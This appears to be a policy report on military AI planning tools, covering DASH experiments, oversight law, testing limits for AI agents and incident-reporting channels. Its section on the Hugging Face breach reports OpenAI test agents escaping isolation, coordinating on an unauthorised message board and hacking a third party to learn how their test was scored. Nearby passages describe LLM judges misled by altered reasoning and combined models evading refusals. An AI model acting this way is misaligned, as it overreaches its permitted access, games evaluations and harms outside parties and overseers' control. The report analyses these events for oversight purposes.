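In DASH 2, seven teams built tools that match weapons to targets. Henley claims in a press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the tools' accuracy was on par with humans. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, told reporters the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true if the human plans were flawed about as often.

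Claude described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A supply tool could make a similar mistake by sending fuel trucks over a road that is on the map but too soft after rain. Only an officer who knows the road would see the problem at once.

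Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley also says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones. A commander needs only one good plan, so the extra options are useful only if a person or another program can sort them.

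DASH 3 produced much better figures. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven teams on complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft to new bases. But the comparison is between the best tool, at 97 per cent, and typical human performance, at 48 per cent, and the best human crew may have done much better than that. Henley doesn't report the average for the seven tools, the number of plans or who judged them.

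Weather was also missing from much of the test because the simulation could not fully include it. Organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Since Claude's example from DASH 2 was about cloud, DASH 3 can't show whether the developers had fixed that kind of error. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is encouraging, but it covers only one experiment and the errors the team could recognise.

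The Air Force chained three tools from different companies for MASH, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One identified what was in the battlespace, another matched forces to it and a third wrote courses of action. Chaining saves time but lets errors accumulate. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86 per cent of the time. These rates are hypothetical because the service was still analysing its data. Henley's account of the latest DASH sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, doesn't give an error rate either.

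### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models as political and military leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as rival nuclear powers. In about 95 per cent of 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Deadlines could make a model much more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced all three. The games also had no control group of human staff, so they don't show that people would have done better.

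*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of simulated teams run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but they could be more aggressive and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

These studies matter for logistics because supply movements can raise tensions, though they provide almost no evidence about whether a model can estimate fuel demand. In January 2022 Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which American officials took as a sign that it was ready to fight. If a model recommends moving fuel and field hospitals to a border early as a precaution, that may be sound logistics. But the other side may still read it as preparation for an attack, a risk that a planner who checks only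 the quantities would miss.

### What the rules expect from the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed civilian rule on human oversight. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have not yet taken effect, and they would not apply to Packhorse whether a filling station or an army used it.

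The Pentagon's weapons directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. The directive also requires clear ways to switch functions on and off, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

Article 14 is more useful for a supply tool because it describes what a reviewer must be able to do. A programme office could use the article's list to check whether a planner can see the age of a stock count, or reject an order without asking a superior. The phrase "appropriate levels" gives the office little to check, and fuel orders aren't a use of force. But the AI Act doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or how long a review should take. An organisation could give its reviewers every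 ability on the list and still give them more recommendations than they can read.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support tools. They want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that relies on AI recommendations, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage. Naming a person seems feasible at any volume, but carefully reviewing everything does not seem feasible at high volume. In DASH 2, a single company's software produced 6,000 solutions in an hour, which would take 100 hours to read at one minute each.

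### Trusting the tool too much or too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a security setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After their first choice, participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. The researchers examined who switched and why.

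People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as competent or well tested. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, so the result may not transfer directly to supply officers, who know their own job well even if they know little about AI.

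In September 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that under 2 per cent of its workforce used AI at work, The War Zone reports. By the following June, his count of users had reached 1.5 million. Many of them have presumably gone from no experience to a little, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the bias, so they may be prone to it if the pattern holds in the armed forces. Better training might help, provided it teaches people how the tools fail as well as how to use them.

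Evidence from serving officers is thinner. Henley reports that operators in DASH 3 began as sceptics and steadily came to trust the software. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, said some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That sounds like sensible use, since Nguyen still expected to do the last fifth of the work. But the press release doesn't show whether operators had also become better at spotting bad plans, which would make their trust well founded, or had simply stopped checking as carefully, which would be automation bias.

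Military users also reject tools. The War Zone recalls tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard one ship, the crew ignored the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. Ignoring bad alerts was arguably good judgement. GAO reports that in a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms, coached the crew and got more sailors to act on the alerts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions and how much from persuading sailors to act on them.

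Maintenance staff can also reasonably reject a correct alert if they don't have time to act on it. Officials from all four services told GAO that overburdened staff were hesitant to work on something that wasn't broken yet.

### Five times as many recommendations

The number of errors that get through review depends on three things:

errors that pass = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

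Suppose Packhorse, a military supply tool, makes 1,000 recommendations a week and 2 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the 20 errors, so 10 get through. The army then extends Packhorse to more depots without hiring more reviewers. It now makes 5,000 recommendations a week, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers are busier and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, so 70 get through. These rates are invented, since no public study reports them for such a tool.

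The software is no less accurate than before, but seven times as many errors reach the trucks. Of the 60 extra errors, 40 come from the larger volume and 20 from weaker review. One reviewer working a 40-hour week would have had 2.4 minutes for each recommendation at the start and would now have 29 seconds. To get back to 10 errors a week, reviewers would have to catch 90 per cent of the mistakes at that pace, or the developer would have to cut the error rate from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

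An average catch rate also hides large differences between types of error. A reviewer might catch nearly every order that exceeds the size of the storage tank but almost none that are wrong because a stock report is missing, since the reviewer sees the same incomplete records as Packhorse. To catch those, the reviewer would need another source of information, such as a phone call to the depot, rather than more time.

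Extra review also has drawbacks. Reviewers reject some correct recommendations, and a fuel order that waits until Monday for approval may arrive too late. If most of the 5,000 recommendations concern filters, it makes little sense to give each filter recommendation the same 29 seconds as one for a fuel convoy.

### Compared with what?

Human staffs also make mistakes, and defenders of these tools reasonably ask critics to count them. If planners working without Packhorse got 5 per cent of 1,000 orders wrong, they would send out 50 bad orders, compared with 10 with the tool and a reviewer. Even the overloaded version, with 70 errors in 5,000 orders, would have a lower error rate than the planners. In that case, rejecting the tool because it makes errors would leave more soldiers short of fuel.

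DASH 3 provides the best support for this argument. More than half of the human plans failed the organisers' own standard, in a simulation without real enemy fire. DASH 2 found people and software about equally accurate. Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of experts and models in a crisis, but a crisis has no set of correct answers, so they could measure differences in behaviour more easily than mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from a person with advice from a machine. The savings that the services reported to GAO can't settle the question, because the Army could not separate the effect of its forecasts from the effects of other changes.

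Software and clerks with the same error rate may do different amounts of harm. Ten clerks at ten depots make different mistakes on different days, and a depot that ordered too much can often help one that ordered too little. If one version of Packhorse serves all ten depots, it can leave all of them short in the same week. But a developer can also fix a fault in shared software once for everybody. A single change would have lifted one DASH 2 algorithm from 70 to over 90 per cent, and no single change could improve ten clerks in the same way.

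The most informative comparison would be between a staff with the tool and the same staff without it. The Air Force set up DASH 2 this way, and its final demonstrations measured the speed, quantity and quality of work by teams with and without the software. But the accuracy figures it published are for the software's recommendations. They show roughly how good the plans were before anyone reviewed them, but not how many bad plans the operators rejected.

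This comparison will also get harder to make. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a tool may lose the ability to do the work themselves. In a few years, a supply staff that has always used Packhorse might do badly without it, so the tool would look better in a test even if it had not improved. To avoid that, an army would have to keep some planners in practice at ordering fuel by hand. It would also need those planners when the network fails.

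## How are the tools tested, and what can a test show?

An army can test a tool for faults before its planners depend on it. One failed trial proves that a fault exists, but proving that faults are rare takes thousands of trials under conditions like those of actual use, and war makes such trials very hard to arrange.

### Two routes to approval

The maker of Packhorse can test its forecasts cheaply by withholding the last six months of a retailer's sales data from the model, generating forecasts for that period and comparing them with what the filling stations sold. No AI law requires this test, but a sensible retailer would ask for the result and then try the tool at a few stations.

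Developers of general language models rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Some also let outsiders, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test a model before release, usually by voluntary agreement. This testing is still immature. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own programmes for evaluating cyber capabilities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats these failures as signs that testing is still largely ad hoc.

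Some civilian products also need a conformity assessment, a formal check against legal requirements before sale. Under the EU AI Act, providers will carry out this check themselves for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. Outside bodies will assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check.

Military testing starts with developmental tests, in which engineers check whether a system meets its specification. Ordinary troops then use it under realistic conditions in operational tests. Finally, an official, usually from outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system, weighing the results against need, cost and schedule.

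| Step | Who carries it out | Who may see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer benchmarks | The maker | Whoever the maker chooses, often the public in summary |
| Outside pre-release testing | A government institute or private evaluator | The maker and the tester, who sometimes publish |
| Conformity assessment | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | Regulators, on request |
| Developmental testing | The contractor and government engineers | The programme office and others in the department |
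| Operational testing | A military test agency, with ordinary troops | The department and Congress; the public saw summaries for major US programmes until July 2026 |
| Decision to field | A senior official | The chain of command |

Operational testing requires more than civilian practice usually does. Testers examine the whole system, including its users, maintenance and communications, and they can have a team play the enemy. For major American weapon programmes, the law generally bars the contractor's employees from the operational test, and the programme can't move to full production until that test is complete. No comparable rule applies when a language model's developer runs its own benchmarks.

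In an operational test of Packhorse, supply soldiers might use it for a week while an opposing team jams the network and alters stock records, conditions the retailer would never test for. But the retailer's test is better in one respect, because a trial at ten filling stations involves real use by customers, while a military exercise only simulates war.

A small software purchase may also never be tested this way. The strictest American rules apply to major weapon programmes, and a tool that orders spare parts would probably not count as one.

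### The Pentagon's smaller test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office oversees the military services' tests of major systems and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The new limit is 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered fielding the best systems quickly.

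The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. This is only a rough measure because it leaves out military staff and counts administrators.

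GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes but concludes that it reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff said that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This warning comes from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, though they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. It doesn't show that a faulty weapon has already reached troops.

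Newer programmes get the least attention. The Pentagon has a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, the test office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on this route. Staff fear that the services could use it to avoid some tests.

Hegseth defended the general trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This can work for equipment that troops use every day, because they find the faults quickly and the maker fixes them. It works much less well for a forecast of wartime demand, because its faults can stay hidden until war begins.

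The public has also lost access to the test results. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to holders of a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses.

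That concern is reasonable for future reports but is a weak reason to hide old ones. Any adversary could have downloaded those years ago, and POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has archived them online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the office is legally required to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

These reports sometimes covered logistics software. For years they described faults in ALIS, the F-35 fighter's maintenance and supply system, including missing and incorrect parts records. A supply officer or a rival vendor could learn from the reports what goes wrong when software manages spares for a whole fleet.

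### Rules for testing AI

The Pentagon's test policies had weaknesses apart from the cuts. In December 2025 GAO compared them with four practices of successful product developers: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital twins (computer models of real systems, kept up to date with the systems' own data) and collecting feedback from users throughout. GAO found that the policies did not consistently reflect these practices and made 13 recommendations.

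The department agreed fully with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly with five. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the Navy rejected the other, which called for test plans to include agreements on how end users would keep giving feedback. The audit was about weapon systems, but continuing user feedback may be the most useful of the four practices for a supply tool, because a planner who knows the depot will notice faults that an engineer can't see. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had not addressed any of the recommendations by 12 August 2026.

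Several offices have issued separate guidance for AI. In April 2024 CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, published a guide to testing AI once engineers have built it into a larger system. The operational test office published a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the research and engineering office added guidance in 2025. Citing the 2025 guidance, Richard and colleagues conclude that current practice monitors the data that go into a system better than it monitors what an AI agent does.

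Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from across the department to assess AI models. The team must write a common framework covering performance standards, test procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework applies to both developing and buying AI, so it could cover a commercial forecasting tool that is not on the test office's list.

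How much it helps will depend on how specific the standards are. A programme office could not measure "reliable forecasts" without a more precise definition. Testers could check Packhorse against a limit on how often it may leave a fuel site empty, set separately for peacetime and for a campaign. The same act requires the department to create a task force on isolated computing environments for AI experiments, where testers could try such cases without affecting live orders.

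The rapid-deployment framework in section 1512 of the House bill for fiscal 2027 would aim to get AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The House Armed Services Committee's text requires compliance with existing test rules and calls for adversarial testing and checks on suppliers. It would also let officials reuse paperwork from earlier authorisations.

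Reuse makes sense for facts that stay the same, such as the security of the data centre. It is riskier for performance, since a new model may fail on tasks that the old one handled well. The test procedures from section 1533 could guard against this if they include a set of military tasks that testers can rerun on each new model.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that Packhorse makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 recommendations. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, and each trial were independent of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials would be

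0.999ⁿ.

A tool that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 recommendations on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent trials without one, so a perfect record over 1,000 trials is weak evidence that its error rate is lower. That chance falls below 5 per cent only at 2,995 trials. An army that runs 2,995 independent trials without a serious error can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that such errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000. A single error during the test would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

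Less ambitious claims take far fewer trials to support. Showing that errors are rarer than 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure. That may be enough for ordering air filters, because a clerk can correct a bad order the next day.

The 2,995 trials must be independent and must match how the tool is used, and these conditions are harder to meet than the number. Packhorse, which makes 1,000 recommendations a week in the earlier example, would reach 2,995 in three weeks, and a computer could replay that many past cases overnight.

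Recommendations made in the same week share the same weather, stock database and roads. If the database is accurate that week, all 1,000 recommendations may be right for that reason alone. Similarly, the 6,000 solutions that one company's software produced in DASH 2 covered only about 20 problems. If solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 6,000. Twenty trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 14 per cent.

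War makes this worse because many recommendations can fail for the same reason. When the enemy jams a region's communications, every site there reports late. Packhorse may then misjudge all of them at once, so the army could see no serious errors for two years and then hundreds in one morning.

Tests also don't match wartime use, because the orders an army can replay come mostly from peacetime. Simulated campaigns help, but their builders have to guess how fast units will burn fuel, and Packhorse may do well simply because it relies on the same assumptions.

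The enemy also chooses the cases the tool faces. A tester who draws situations at random might meet a rare weakness once in 1,000 trials. An opponent who discovers that Packhorse mishandles missing stock reports can cause missing stock reports every day, and the 1 in 1,000 figure no longer applies. The best preparation is a red team, which attacks the tool to find its weaknesses. Under section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. But a red team's attacks aren't random draws either, so although they can uncover weaknesses, they can't be plugged into the formula to produce an error rate.

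### Claims, evidence and an argument

An assurance case is a structured way to say what test results prove. It consists of a claim about what must be true for a system to be acceptable for a given use, evidence from observations of the system, and an argument for why the test evidence supports the claim about real use.

For Packhorse in a depot at home, the claim might be that its fuel orders leave a site empty less than once in 1,000 site-weeks. The evidence could be a year in which Packhorse proposed orders while planners kept ordering by hand, so that the army could compare the two. The argument would be that next year's demand, suppliers and record-keeping will resemble this year's, which is a fairly good argument in peacetime.

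If the army uses the same evidence to make the same kind of claim about a theatre campaign, the evidence is just as accurate but no longer supports the claim, because demand and delivery times in the campaign won't resemble last year's. Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of case. The programme looks well tested because it has a clear requirement and many test results, but nobody has examined whether the results show that the tool meets the requirement.

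The Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity, technology readiness levels, doesn't cover that step either. It runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One successful demonstration is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for a learned model than for a pump.

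Browne and Bailey propose that an AI system also meet minimum standards on five criteria: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Checking data readiness would have revealed the campaign problem, because someone would have had to ask whether the training data cover a war. Alignment is harder to test, and they concede that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement.

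### When the tool is an agent

Packhorse as described so far makes one recommendation at a time. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to consult, using other software and often remembering earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

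In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined what can support such promises. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 documented test practices. For each method, they asked what it assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed a dozen specialists found through personal contacts. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

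| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent constructs new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent can gain tools and data feeds after approval |
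| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Stored memories change behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents send one another free text that nobody specified |
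| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in on time | The agent changes and acts too fast for a person to keep up |

The study leaves out rule-based software, conventional machine learning, and chatbots that answer single questions and keep no memory of them, so it doesn't cover Packhorse's reorder formula or forecasting model. It would cover the chat window if the maker let the chatbot query depots, store last week's plan and pass tasks to other programs.

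One of the study's five scenarios involves this kind of planning. A commander gives an agent a campaign objective, and the agent develops courses of action over an extended planning cycle. It assigns parts of the work to three subagents, which model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and it then combines their results. It retains earlier options, and when the weather or the enemy's position changes, it revises its priorities without waiting for instructions.

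Suppose the supply subagent assumes that a brigade will still be west of a river on Thursday, while the strike subagent assumes that it will already have crossed. Each plan is sound on its own assumption, and each subagent would pass its own test, but the combined plan sends the fuel to the wrong bank. Testing the subagents separately could not reveal this fault, because it appears only when the agent combines their plans. In a human staff, the supply and operations officers would probably have found the contradiction when they discussed their plans, but the agent has replaced that discussion.

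Two staffs could give the system identical information and receive different plans. Both plans might be good, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. But a tester who approves one plan learns little about the next. To judge the system, the tester must run the same problem many times and measure how widely the plans vary.

The system's memory can also change its behaviour after testing. If it remembers from months of exercises that a certain port is always open, it may prefer that port in a real campaign. The usual procedure doesn't require a new test, because the version number hasn't changed. Wiping the memory would return the system to its tested state, but the memory is much of the reason for buying it.

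The case against current tests rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement. Richard and colleagues infer the problems from how agents work and how testers describe their methods, and they did not test any military agent. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The study gives good reasons to doubt that passing a test predicts how an agent will behave in service, but it does not estimate how often the prediction fails.

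### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues don't conclude that testing agents is pointless. They argue that an army should give up the broad claim that a system is safe and reliable, and try to support ten narrower ones. Applied to the planning agent, three of these concern what it may do:

- it works only within a stated role and context;
- evaluators can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable;
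- software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen.

The third looks the most practical for logistics. An army can write a rule that no agent may release a fuel convoy without a named officer's approval, and ordinary software can enforce it however the agent reasons. But such a rule can't ensure that the convoy is going to the right place.

Testing an agent is harder because the evaluator has to inspect its steps as well as its result. Developers increasingly use another language model as the judge, since people can't read thousands of long records. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

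Three more claims concern change over time. Testers should be able to distinguish a real change in the agent's behaviour from normal variation, trace it to its cause, and correct everything that depends on faulty information before the error has consequences. If an officer corrects the belief that the port is open, the supply subagent must stop using that belief, and any summary or draft plan that repeats it must be corrected. An army could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, periodically give it and the current version the same problems, and investigate when their answers differ.

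The remaining four concern groups of agents. Testers should establish confidence in the assembled system afresh, observe the messages that pass between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. One experiment shows why testing each model alone isn't enough. Two models complied with under 3 per cent of a malicious user's requests when used separately, but the user got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The figures don't transfer to a planning staff's work because the experiment tested a deliberate attack, but a planning system could also be less safe than its parts.

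Many of the methods behind these claims are recent proposals that nobody has validated in military command. Some also produce evidence only once the agent is in service, so officials must keep renewing the decision to field it. They would need to set a date or event at which the old evidence expires, and name someone to collect more, since some officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring their systems.

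None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it for later work because testing it requires experiments on people, and because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent the right amount without first measuring how reliable the agent is. The largest gap is therefore in human supervision, the safeguard on which militaries rely most.

### Twenty steps in a row

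As with the chained tools in MASH, errors can accumulate over an agent's steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to turn a commander's request into a fuel plan, such as finding the latest stock count, checking the roads and assigning trucks. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one plan in five would contain an error, even though each step does very well when tested separately. For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time. Demonstrating that for a single step by the method above would take nearly 6,000 independent trials without a failure.

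The 82 per cent figure holds only if the agent never corrects its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them, each step would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 90 per cent.

War can raise or lower the share of plans that are free of errors. If failures cluster, so that the agent gets nearly everything right on most days and nearly everything wrong when the network is down, more than 82 per cent of its plans may be sound, but the bad ones would all occur during an attack. The 99 per cent reliability per step is also a peacetime result. If jamming and false reports cut it to 95 per cent, only about 36 per cent of the plans would be free of errors.

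A test that scores each step separately would also miss some wartime errors. If the agent retrieves a six-day-old stock count, it has completed that step, and it may process the number perfectly in the next 19. The test would record 20 successes even if the depot in the resulting fuel plan were already empty.

An army can get a better result by giving the agent fewer steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a chain of five succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, and a planner can check the stock count before the agent starts on the trucks. This is slower, and the planner has to know how to do the rest of the work.

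## Who learns of it when a tool goes wrong?

No test finds every fault, so an army also needs to hear about faults that appear in use. Take the fuel site that ran dry for about 19 hours because Packhorse counted missing daily reports as zero consumption. Suppose a convoy arrives during those hours, waits until the next day and drives on with no one hurt. The soldiers at the site know the fuel was late, and one of them may work out why. But Packhorse will repeat the mistake at other sites until the people who maintain the software learn of it.

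### Civilian channels

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if the system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count as serious incidents. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted. The duty will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

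Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers injuries or deaths that follow the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over the model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over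 $1 billion in damage, so a late fuel delivery would fall far below the threshold.

Anyone can report an incident to voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database, but these rely heavily on press coverage, and the people who run them can't demand records from a company or an army.

Aviation has the best-known channel for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

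Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The regulator doesn't use the reports to punish the people who file them, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

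### Do a developer's duties reach classified use?

The EU duty to report serious incidents probably doesn't cover a failure inside an army's own system. The AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system, and the Act's military exclusion applies to AI systems. No court has ruled on the question.

SB 53 has no general exemption for military customers, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The provisions on injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model contain no such exception, so a developer might owe California a report about a model on a Pentagon network. But the developer usually can't see into that network, and if it did learn of an event there, federal secrecy law would stop it from sending classified details to a state office.

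### How the Hugging Face breach came out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI published that report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own the same day. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

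Just over six weeks after the breach, other developers could read three accounts of it. The process had weaknesses, since OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents and METR called its own investigation brief. It is unclear whether SB 53 required any of this disclosure, because the attack injured nobody.

The victim was a separate company, so it could disclose the incident without OpenAI's permission. In the fuel example, the site that ran out belongs to the same army that runs Packhorse, and its commander can't publish what happened because the network is classified.

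### What triggers a military report

The US military has several reporting channels. Each has its own trigger, and a bad recommendation may set off none of them.

A mishap investigation follows an unplanned event that injures people or damages property. Damage from direct enemy action does not count as a mishap. The class of mishap determines how thorough the investigation is. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, Class A covers a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Class B starts at $600,000 in damage, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and some classes also cover lesser injuries.

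Safety investigators can promise some witnesses confidentiality, and the services may then use the testimony only to prevent further accidents. A commander who wants evidence for disciplinary action must order a separate inquiry, whose investigators take their own statements. This protection gives a mechanic who skipped a check a reason to admit it.

Defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. A cyber incident is an action through a computer network that compromises, or could harm, a contractor's system or the defence information on it. A contractor therefore has to report an intruder altering stock records in its system, but not a bad forecast the model makes because the records are incomplete.

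A civilian-harm assessment begins when the department receives information that its operations may have killed or injured civilians. It concerns what the operation did to them, so a supply error matters only if it contributed to that harm.

An after-action review has no damage threshold. A unit meets after an exercise or operation to discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. A late fuel delivery would probably come up. But the staff may record only that the fuel was late, and the record often stays in the unit unless someone submits it to a wider lessons-learned system.

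### One late convoy, four endings

The table follows the fuel error through each channel. The last two rows are proposals in Congress, not law.

| Channel | Convoy delayed, no injuries | Officer catches the error | Vehicle lost | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| Voluntary database | Only if it becomes public | Only if it becomes public | Only if it becomes public | Only if it becomes public |
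| Aviation reporting | No | No | No | No, unless aircraft are involved |
| Mishap investigation | No | No | Yes for a crash, no for enemy fire | Only for accidental injury or damage |
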